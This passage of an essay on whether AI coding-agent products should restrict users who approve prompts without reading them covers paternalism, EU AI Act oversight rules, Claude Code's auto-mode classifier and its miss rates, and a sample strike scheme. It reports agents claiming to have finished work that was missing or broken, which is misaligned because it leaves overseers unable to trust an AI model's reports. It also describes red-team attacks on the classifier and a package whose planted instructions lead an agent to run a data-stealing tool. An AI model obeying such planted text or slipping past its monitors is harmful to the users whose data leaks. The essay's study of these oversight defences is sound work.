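The clinician's patient hasn't agreed to treatment based on an AI recommendation that nobody checked. Restricting the clinician to protect him is ordinary prevention of harm to others, because a patient who doesn't know that his doctor skipped a check can't choose to avoid the risk. This differs from professional licensing, which Dworkin called "impure" paternalism because it restricts practitioners to protect clients who might willingly have used an unlicensed one. But the restriction can also harm the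 patient, as a nearly hard stop did when it delayed four patients' drugs. A hospital therefore has to compare an inattentive doctor who has the tool with the same doctor working without it.

### People who never accepted the risk

The best argument for restricting the developer concerns the customers in the database. They didn't choose the agent, can't see how she supervises it and gain little from the time she saves. Mill treats conduct that affects others as a private matter only if they consent freely and without being deceived, and nobody asked these customers for their consent.

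But the customers didn't consent to the vendor's or the employer's part in the risk either. The vendor built an agent that makes mistakes, and the employer gave it access to live data. If the vendor can protect them by blocking a dangerous command, it doesn't need to suspend the developer. Dworkin argued that authorities should choose the least restrictive way to reach their goal, even if it is expensive. He proposed this as a limit on paternalistic laws, but a company protecting third parties also has no reason to take away more freedom than it needs to.

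Whether a suspension is justified also depends on the size of the risk. Suppose one command in 1,000 would harm customers, and the developer would approve 86.4% of those, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. If she handles 100 commands a day, a three-day suspension prevents about 0.26 harmful approvals, provided she does nothing riskier in the meantime. That is roughly one harmful approval prevented for every four suspensions, or twelve days without the agent. Those twelve days are a small loss compared with a hospital losing its only copy of its records, but a large one compared with an error that someone could undo from a backup in ten minutes.

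The interests of third parties therefore justify restricting access to systems where a mistake would seriously hurt them and neither a block nor a backup would protect them, but not restricting everyone who clicks through prompts quickly.

### Competent users who think a prompt is worthless

Opponents of restriction can also draw on Mill. He thought that even the most ordinary person knows her own circumstances far better than anyone else does, and that outsiders who interfere rely on general presumptions that may not fit her. A rule that treats every approval under two seconds as neglect relies on such a presumption. Professionals are also often right that a prompt is bad, as the doctors in the Seoul study were.

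In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) warned that adults treated as children will in time become like children, because people who aren't allowed to choose for themselves lose the ability to judge. If a product sets how long a developer must look at every command, she may stop deciding which ones need a close look.

Mill's point about self-knowledge has limits, because he was writing about a person's own feelings and circumstances. The effect of a command on a database is a technical fact, and a confident expert can get it wrong. For instance, prescribers were usually wrong when they overrode the outpatient kidney alerts.

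A user who approves a command before reading it is betting that commands of its kind are safe. That may be sensible with her own files, but with customer records she saves the time and the customers bear any loss, so they have a stake in how she decides what to read. Still, if she has found the prompts useless, the vendor should have evidence that they usually deserve attention before it penalises her for skipping them.

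### Agreeing to be restricted

A vendor could reply that users agreed to possible suspension when they accepted its terms of use. If that consent is genuine, the suspension isn't paternalistic, because paternalism means acting without the person's consent.

Dworkin's example of genuine advance consent is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, so that the Sirens couldn't lure him away. He asked for a specific restraint and knew why he would need it. A developer who knows she gets careless late in the day could do something similar by turning on a lockout for herself. Accepting a clause deep in a contract doesn't show the same consent. If a vendor thinks a half-second click shows that the user hasn't read a prompt, it can't consistently treat the same kind of click on "I agree" as informed consent to a suspension.

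Consent is more meaningful if the product explains the rule in a few sentences during set-up and lets people who refuse it use low-risk features. A developer may not get that choice, because her employer signs the contract. Her consent also doesn't count as consent from the customers, who aren't party to the agreement.

Restricting a paying user also raises a question of fairness. The suspended Tesla owner in the InsideEVs story was paying about $100 a month for Full Self-Driving, so five days without it cost him roughly $16. The story relies on a TikTok clip he posted of the suspension notice on the car's screen. Under the subscription terms, Tesla bills monthly until the customer cancels and doesn't guarantee uninterrupted access. InsideEVs also reports that Tesla gives no partial refunds when outages or software faults interrupt the service, so it wasn't singling him out.

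When Tesla suspends drivers and keeps their fee, it earns money for a service it has decided to withhold. Even if $16 never influenced a decision, suspended drivers have reason to suspect that it did. Crediting them for the lost days would remove that suspicion. Tesla could argue that these drivers lost access through their own conduct, and that a refund would soften a penalty meant to protect other road users, but losing the feature would still penalize them.

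### Privacy, disability and urgent work

A restriction also imposes costs on people it never restricts, because a product has to monitor everyone to find the inattentive users.

Some monitoring is easy to justify. Mill suggested that sellers of poison could record each buyer's name and stated purpose, which would barely inconvenience honest buyers but make misuse easier to trace. A log of who approved which deletion serves a similar purpose. A camera that tracks the user's eyes is far more intrusive, especially at home, where it may film the user's family. Even timing data becomes sensitive when a vendor turns it into a profile of how carefully a named person works, which that person's employer might ask to see. A vendor should use the least intrusive signal that works, and only to protect the people at risk.

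Attention signals can also be inaccurate for people with disabilities. A blind developer may listen to commands through a fast screen reader and never open the visual details panel. Camera-based tracking may classify someone with involuntary eye movements as distracted. People with attention difficulties, and many people with no diagnosis, may approve commands in quick bursts and check the results afterwards.

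Requiring several strikes gives little protection to careful users whose way of working is mistaken for carelessness. Suppose a rule wrongly flags 1% of most people's careful approvals, but 50% of one such user's. If strikes didn't expire, most careful users would get their third false strike after an average of 300 approvals, but she would get hers after an average of six. The vendor should give her another way to show that she has checked what she approved, without making her disclose a medical condition. If it can't, it shouldn't restrict people based on the signal the rule uses.

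A restriction can also do harm if it comes at the wrong time. An engineer restoring a failed payment system may approve commands quickly to end the outage sooner, and locking them out would prolong it for the customers the restriction was meant to protect. Mill accepted that society should sometimes not hold people responsible, because controlling them would do more harm than it prevented. In an emergency, the product can block the most dangerous commands and delay any wider restriction until the work is finished. Some users will falsely claim an emergency, but the product can record the claim for someone to examine later.

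### Who should decide?

The vendor has records of every prompt and click, but it may not know whether a database is live or whether a colleague checks the developer's work. It also has an interest in blaming users for its agent's mistakes. The developer's employer knows her role and is responsible to the customers. It also has milder options, such as limiting her to test data until she has had more training. But it controls her pay, so she may hesitate to challenge its decision.

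For work like hers, the employer should decide who may use an agent on live systems, and the vendor should supply the blocks and the logs. Hospitals should make the same decision for their clinicians. A professional body can step in when a clinician's neglect would endanger patients wherever she worked, because it can have her peers examine her treatment decisions, which would be much more informative than counting the alerts she had closed. Regulators are too remote to judge individual lapses, but they can set minimum rules for the companies that do. People who use an agent privately on their own files should decide for themselves.

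### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These rules divide the work between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, according to the German technology association VDE.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build in safeguards, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. They must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.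 For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, but the article does not similarly require it to suspend a person.

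Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. The stand-alone group includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. Most were still unfinished in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated that month.

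Article 26 doesn't cover the hobbyist because he uses his agent privately. The developer's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, since that category depends on listed uses and products rather than how much damage a mistake could do. The clinician's tool could be high-risk if it is part of a medical device. AI in such devices must comply by August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

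The two articles neither require nor forbid companies to restrict individual users. UN Regulation 171, by contrast, requires carmakers to lock out some drivers. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, though other laws, such as those on employment and data protection, still apply. The two articles may still affect restrictions indirectly. A hospital that knew its overseer approved everything without reading it would struggle to show that she was competent and well supported, so it might have to retrain or replace her. While she remained the overseer, a lockout that stopped her from disregarding the system's output or shutting the system down would conflict with the purpose of Article 14.

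Article 14 also gives companies a reason to distinguish between kinds of override. It requires high-risk systems to let a doctor override an AI system's warning when she disagrees with it. A developer who approves an agent's command unread is deferring to the software, which is closer to automation bias. A scheme that counted both as lapses would discourage the doctor from using her own judgement. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that AI systems already penalise the person who can override them, and that nobody has explained how to enforce the oversight requirement.

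### The minimum of fair procedure

A user facing a restriction should get notice, reasons, a proportionate penalty, a chance to appeal and an end date, because the company may be wrong about her.

Dworkin put a heavy burden of proof on authorities that want to restrict people for their own good. Adapting a maxim from criminal law, he wrote that it is better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. If this means that a wrongful restriction is ten times as bad as a missed one, a company should restrict a user only when it is at least 91% (10/11) sure that the user was neglectful. In the earlier example of a two-second rule, 31% of strikes were false, so a single strike makes neglect only 69% likely. Dworkin was writing about people who endanger only themselves, and a lower standard may be fair when customers or patients are at risk. The company should still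 choose a standard in advance and check whether its strikes meet it.

Users need notice before any strike counts, and a warning with each strike. The provider can explain what kind of conduct counts as a lapse and what the penalty is without publishing an exact time limit that users could wait out.

The reasons should be specific enough for the user to dispute them. The notice on the Tesla owner's screen gave the exact minute when his features would return, but the only explanation was his "recent driving data". The developer should be able to see which commands led to her strikes, when she approved them and why the company thinks she didn't check them.

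A proportionate restriction blocks only the actions that the user has made risky by ignoring prompts. The first penalty in the invented scheme does this, but the second takes away the whole agent, including its ability to explain code, even though explaining code can't delete anyone's records.

An appeal has to be decided soon enough to help the user, and the developer's wasn't. If nobody can review a short lockout within minutes, the product could let her keep working with a colleague's approval until someone can. A suspension lasting several days can usually wait until someone has heard the appeal, and the product can block the most dangerous commands until then.

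Finally, strikes should expire, as restrictions should, because old lapses are poor evidence of how someone works now. Where Article 26 requires a deployer to keep logs for six months, an expired strike can stay in the log, but the company should no longer count it.

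## What could a product do instead of restricting the user?

Developers can make a product less dependent on the user reading every prompt, so that less goes wrong when she stops. They can ask her about fewer, larger decisions, leave routine ones to an automated check, limit the damage a bad command can do, or write prompts that she can't answer without thinking.

| Alternative | How it reduces harm | Evidence | Main cost |
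|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about whole plans | The user judges the goal and method before work starts | Users push back on plans far more than on commands, but nobody has shown that harm falls | A plausible plan can contain a bad step |
| Automated check | A second model blocks risky commands | Large tests, mostly run or paid for by the vendor | Nobody sees the commands it misses |
| Limiting damage | A mistake can't reach anything valuable, or someone can undo it | Few measurements, but the protection doesn't depend on attention | Set-up work, and some tasks need live systems |
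| Prompts that require thought | The user has to form a judgement before continuing | Several experiments with mixed results | Time and effort at every prompt |

### Asking about plans

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the user's files until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, she can tell the agent to keep planning, approve the plan and check each edit herself, or approve it and let auto mode review the rest. She can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

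The developer moving customer records could then read one page instead of a hundred commands. If the plan ended with deleting the old table and she wanted to keep it for another month, she would notice at once. Users reject 39% of plans, which means many of them engage with what they are asked to approve.

A product can also ask questions only at particular moments. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their preferences matched the problems they had experienced. Among those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to pause when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

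But people also accept bad plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues put errors into the plans for three of five writing tasks, and participants judged those plans less accurately than the sound ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents that handle everyday tasks, warns that participants may have overlooked wrong but convincing steps. It also notes that controlling the agent can take more effort than doing a simple task, such as setting an alarm, yourself.

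An agent can carry out a good plan badly. For example, the plan may correctly call for deleting the old table, and the agent may then delete the wrong one. In Wu's survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A careless approval can also do more harm when it covers a whole plan. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permission checks, approving the plan can turn off nearly all further prompts.

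### Auto mode, step by step

In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default. When the agent proposes an action, the product goes through these steps until one of them settles the matter:

1. If the user or her employer has written a rule that covers the action, the product generally follows it.
2. The product lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder without review.
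3. It sends almost everything else, including most shell commands, to a classifier. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking.
4. If the fast pass flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.

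Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate probe scans those contents and adds a warning for the agent if anything looks suspicious.

The second pass makes the product less annoying but less safe. In Anthropic's early tests, the fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones from real sessions. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic tested only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

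In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own absolute bans. By default, it also blocks actions such as changing a production database or deleting cloud storage in bulk. The user can lift many of these default blocks, but she has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, she would probably have to tell the agent which production database it may change, which takes more thought than clicking "approve".

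After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the product goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If she approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. When the agent has no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

These prompts probably deserve more attention than the ones they replace. If one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous and the classifier has the error rates from Anthropic's early tests, about one block in six would involve a dangerous action. But according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A user who keeps seeing false alarms for that reason could start approving by habit again.

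### Does auto mode reduce harm?

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because a safety system had flagged the sessions. Anthropic also drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

Differences in flagging could reverse the result. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions. Anthropic didn't publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

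People also choose a mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions give more chances to harm production systems, regardless of who reviews the commands. But auto-mode sessions may contain more actions that could go wrong, because the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

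Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more controlled test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested the classifier, partly on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to the withheld attacks, where the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. But Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so the 7% figure does not estimate how often the classifier misses dangerous commands in ordinary work.

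The Trajectory Labs tests of hidden instructions suggest that automatic review helps most when the agent is easy to fool. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but hardly any succeeded without it. A similar automatic reviewer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

In an August 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a tool to fetch some files before running the tests. The tool secretly steals data. He wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop this, because the command looks like ordinary preparation.

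### When nobody sees the missed command

Anthropic's testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so losing their review would have made little difference. But a user who is present can also notice a mistake soon after it happens. In Wu's survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it run until 5 a.m. If such an agent deleted the wrong data at 10:30, it could build on the mistake for six and a half hours before anyone looked.

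Auto mode may also lead people to give agents more work. The classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%, so auto mode would lose its advantage over manual approval if agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands. That seems unlikely on present evidence, since Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project).

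### Limiting what a mistake can damage

An agent can't delete customer records it has no access to. The developer could rehearse the migration on a database of invented customers in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. This protects the real customers' records even if she approves every command without reading it.

A sandbox can work alongside auto mode. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The agent has to list the addresses a command needs, and if the classifier approves them, the product lets only that command reach them.

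Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the wider network breaks the isolation. The developer also has to run the migration on real data eventually. She can take a backup first, so that she can restore any wrongly deleted records in an hour. But a backup doesn't help if the agent publishes the records, so the company still needs to limit where the agent can send them.

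An employer can forbid the AI from taking certain actions. Claude Code enforces these bans in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks. Nuro's engineers use them to stop recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything inside it. A ban is more reliable than an instruction in the conversation, which can disappear when the product shortens a long session. However, a rule that matches the wording of a command may miss the same action written another way.

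The product can require a second person to approve the most serious actions. By default, auto mode stops the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. This helps only if the reviewer looks, and Koppel and colleagues observed some nurses confirming high-risk drugs without reviewing them. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch only about 25%. A second reviewer is therefore most useful for decisions rare enough that both people will take them seriously.

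Developers seem to want this kind of protection. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. About half of the developers already restricted what their agents could access, and half required extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The survey doesn't measure how much harm these measures prevent, but the argument for them depends less on how users behave than the argument for prompts does.

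### Making the user think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and pushes the person to reason about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient had the most carbohydrates and what to replace it with. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

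Some participants saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. The first two rows of the table cover questions where the system was wrong about the ingredient. The last three give average ratings on a five-point scale.

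| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted its suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but on questions the system got wrong, participants were still far less accurate than people who had no AI. Across all questions, the designs made no significant difference to accuracy.

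Users found the forcing designs significantly more complex, while differences in trust and willingness to use the system were not statistically significant. But people who did better on the questions the system got wrong tended to like and trust it less. A company that chose its prompts by user ratings might therefore reject effective ones.

The system in this experiment was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so participants had regular reasons to doubt it. But a coding agent's user may go through hundreds of commands without encountering a dangerous one. Waiting 30 seconds for each of the developer's hundred commands would also take 50 minutes a day.

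Ghosh and colleagues applied forcing questions to plans, which come up less often. They divided 214 people into four groups. Before giving a final verdict on a plan, one group identified an assumption behind a step, another considered what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and the fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who were asked what would happen if a step changed. But the assumptions group didn't do significantly better than the group that clicked "Proceed", so the study doesn't show that either question is better than none. Participants still considered the what-if question more helpful.

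The study's adjusted analysis also conflicts with its unadjusted figures. The assumptions group had the most accurate feedback in the unadjusted figures, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no question. The two analyses also disagree about which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in one of them.

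In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which users earn access to AI-written text by doing some of the work first. Their 398 participants each wrote an essay about the four-day working week. In one group, a chatbot could coach participants from the start but would write text for them only after they had stated a position and given an argument for it. In another group, the chatbot could write text after a matching delay, whatever participants had written.

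People who had to engage reported more effort than those with an ordinary chatbot, but they didn't take significantly longer overall. When they later looked for errors in AI-written passages, they worked faster than the group with the matching delay and found errors about as accurately. The researchers recruited the delayed group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the result suggests that a product might do better to restore a feature once the user has done the required thinking than after a fixed wait.

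The wider evidence is mixed, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of several ways to improve how people rely on AI. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing functions can even worsen automation bias. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing functions in single sessions, which leaves users little time to find shortcuts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text.

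The product could ask questions whose answers it can check, which would be harder to get past with meaningless text. Before the agent deletes anything, the product could ask the developer how many customer records she expects to lose. If she enters 40 and the command would delete 40,000, the product holds the command. This resembles Buçinca's answer-first design, but it would need its own test, and it only works for actions whose effects the product can calculate in advance.

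### Where someone still has to pay attention

Some decisions depend on facts that no classifier has. For example, two customer records with the same name may belong to one person or to two, or the company may have promised a customer by phone that it would keep her old invoices. A classifier can flag deleting records as risky, but it has no access to the phone call.

Messages to other people raise a similar problem, because the sender knows the relationship and has to deal with the consequences. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, another company in Vorwerck's article, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. The Nuro engineer, who uses auto mode for all his coding, switches back to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' work.

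These decisions also take more effort than clicking "approve." Mitchell and colleagues note that the approver must anticipate unintended outcomes, follow a multi-step plan and remember what the agent has already done, and that current interfaces aren't designed to support this. A product that leaves only the hard decisions to its user should give her the relevant records and history with each question.

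The law sometimes requires a person to be involved too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An agent that refused customers credit could be making such decisions, but one running an ordinary database migration probably wouldn't be. A company that relies on human review to comply can't safely hand that review to another model.

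Putting a person in the role does not guarantee careful review either. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes research in which doctors reading mammograms failed to act when the software missed an irregularity. It also cites a more recent study in which even very experienced radiologists showed automation bias.

Finally, some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email to customers or deleting a table that has no backup. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, and the Gusto engineer decides when to do so by weighing the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be. In the developer's migration, the final deletion of the old records would need that kind of review, preferably by her and a colleague, who should have a recent backup and know exactly how many records will be deleted.

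## If a product does restrict users, how should the scheme be built and tested?

Research on crime and on business regulation suggests that a company should detect lapses often and respond mildly at first. Neither field deals with people who click through software prompts, so a company would have to test any scheme it based on this research.

### What research on sanctions predicts

In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence on crime, Nagin concludes that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. In Florida, an arrest has much more serious consequences once a person turns 18, but a study of individual crime histories found no significant drop in offending at that age. California threatened people who had two serious felony convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people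 with one such conviction, but the prison terms probably cost far more than the avoided crimes. By contrast, doubling police patrols at high-crime locations reduced crime calls by 6% to 13% in a randomised experiment.

Getting caught must still lead to a penalty. In another experiment that Nagin describes, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced imminent jail time, even a short stay.

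Suppose a user approves ten dangerous commands without reading them. If the product has a 20% chance of detecting each lapse, it has an 89% chance of catching her at least once. If it has only a 1% chance per lapse, that falls to 10%, so she will probably avoid the penalty, even one as severe as a month's suspension.

Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, an American probation programme built on this principle, combines close monitoring and random drug tests with swift, certain sanctions for every violation. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works, rates it ineffective because it had no significant effect on new arrests or convictions. People may have followed the probation rules more closely without committing fewer crimes. A software scheme could fail in the same way if users learned to pass its checks but didn't catch dangerous commands any more often.

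Deterrence also depends on people making a choice, and some users don't notice that they have stopped reading the prompts. Nagin suggests that arrest deters people partly because their friends and family disapprove. A strike that only the user can see brings no such disapproval. Showing it to the user's manager would, but it would also turn a safety measure into workplace surveillance.

Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend responding to lapses with both persuasion and sanctions. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains that under their model, a regulator first appeals to a firm's sense of responsibility and uses coercion only as a last resort. Braithwaite's reason, quoted in *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), is that "sometimes punishment works and sometimes it backfires", and the same is true of persuasion. Starting mildly lets the regulator find out which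 firms need stronger measures. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite adds a matching ladder of supports and lists studies as evidence that the approach works.

But an inspector can listen to a firm's explanation and decide whether to believe it. A product that only counts strikes copies the escalating penalties without this step, so it needs a person who can hear the user's side.

### One scheme for an agent with access to live systems

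Suppose the developer's employer uses a coding agent that can change the company's production systems. A classifier reviews routine commands, so she sees only the high-risk prompts, about ten a week. The employer adopts the scheme below. The numbers in it are starting points for a trial, not findings.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Prompts that count | Requests to delete or overwrite live data, change who has access to a system, or send data outside the company |
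| Check question | After one in five approvals, chosen at random, the product holds the command, hides it and asks what it would change |
| Strike | A wrong answer |
| Expiry | 28 days after the strike |
| One strike: feedback | The user sees the command beside her answer and decides again whether to run it |
| Two strikes: slower confirmation | Before approving a high-risk command, she enters how many records or accounts she expects it to affect |
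| Three strikes: no unattended high-risk actions | The agent takes these actions only while she is present; everything else still runs in autonomous mode |
| Four strikes: second approval | A colleague or administrator must also approve each high-risk action |
| Route back | Passing a ten-minute review exercise moves her back one step, though her strikes remain until they expire |
| Appeal | A contested strike doesn't count until an engineer outside her team has examined it |
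| Emergency | She can switch off the check questions and extra steps for an hour, and someone reviews each use the next working day |

The developer is moving 41,200 customer records over several weeks. One Wednesday she approves a request to delete a table, and the product asks her which table the command would delete. She picks a temporary copy, but the command would have deleted the live invoices. The product gives her a strike that nobody else sees and shows her the command again, and she cancels it.

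The following Tuesday she gets another strike, and from then on she has to enter the number of records she expects each high-risk command to change. On Friday she answers a question wrongly and contests the resulting strike. An engineer finds that the prompt displayed an out-of-date count and that most of her colleagues got the same question wrong, so he cancels the strike.

She gets her third valid strike the next Monday, when the agent has moved 18,000 records. The agent finishes its current batch and then waits for her before changing the live database again. She had planned to let it run overnight, so the migration is delayed by a day.

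On Wednesday night the company's payment system fails. She declares an emergency and uses the agent to repair the system without the extra confirmations. On Thursday she passes the review exercise and can leave the agent unattended again. If she gets another question wrong before her first strike expires, a colleague will have to approve her high-risk commands.

### Choosing the prompts and defining a strike

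The employer needs a fixed list of the actions that count, because people disagree about what is risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model classify 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. A fixed list will miss some dangerous actions, but users can know in advance which prompts could lead to a strike.

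Users must also be able to judge the prompts on the list. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what careful evaluation finds given enough time. An employer could give several engineers an hour with a sample of its prompts. If they can't tell good commands from bad ones, the employer should rewrite the prompts before giving anyone a strike.

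A check question is fairer than a time limit, because a developer who approves a familiar command quickly can still say what it does. The table shows what would happen over 28 days to users who answer eight questions, if their accuracy stays the same.

| Share of questions the user gets wrong | At least one strike | At least three strikes | At least four strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
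| 30% | 94% | 45% | 19% |
| 70% | over 99% | 99% | 94% |

A third of very careful users would get a strike within four weeks, so one strike brings only feedback. Over a year, at least 7% of them would reach three strikes at some point. Even the later steps therefore have to be tolerable for someone who doesn't deserve them.

A user can also learn to answer the questions without thinking about the command. She might memorise the table's name and never consider whether to delete it. So the company can't judge the scheme by how well people answer.

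The 28-day expiry resembles a practice that Google's engineers use for unreliable services. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service that may fail up to 1,000 times per million requests over four weeks. If it fails more often, the team stops releasing changes, except for urgent and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. The policy states that it isn't meant as a punishment, and it doesn't require a team to change its plans over an outage caused by a company-wide network fault. The employer could likewise cancel every strike from a question that most users get wrong.

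Because strikes expire, some carelessness goes unrestricted. A user who gets one strike every 30 days will only ever receive feedback, but if she is asked two questions a week, she is answering about seven in eight correctly.

### Making each step useful

Showing the user her lapse takes a few seconds, but the effect of this feedback may fade quickly, as the effect of a visible failure did in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

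In the slower confirmation, the user estimates the action's effect before she sees the real number, so she can't copy it from the screen. With two high-risk prompts a day at 20 seconds each, this takes her 40 seconds a day. It works only when the product can calculate the effect in advance.

If a product stops users from running high-risk actions unattended, it sends more prompts to people who are already missing them. In one simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the reviewer starts to tire after 25 reviews. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions went to the reviewer. The simulation assumes that people tire in this way, so it can't show how much real users would miss, but the restriction could plausibly backfire like this.

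The agent can limit this by grouping related actions into one request, which Mitchell and colleagues call batch review. The developer might then approve the week's deletions together on Tuesday morning, when she is fresh. The product should also cap these requests per day and hold the rest until the next day. Each batch should be small enough to read properly.

A second approver can catch mistakes that a tired user misses. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems after an outage involving Kiro, its AI coding tool. The company blamed misconfigured access controls and said the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, according to TechTarget. Amazon didn't describe the review as a penalty for particular engineers. If an action is dangerous enough, an employer can require a second person to approve it no matter who the user is, which removes the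 need for strikes.

The colleague may also approve without reading, especially if a late migration would hurt them both. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an overseer not benefit from the output being approved. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person, and slowing the agents down or adding reviewers if requests exceed it. Without that limit, the scheme would just move the fatigue to the most helpful member of the team.

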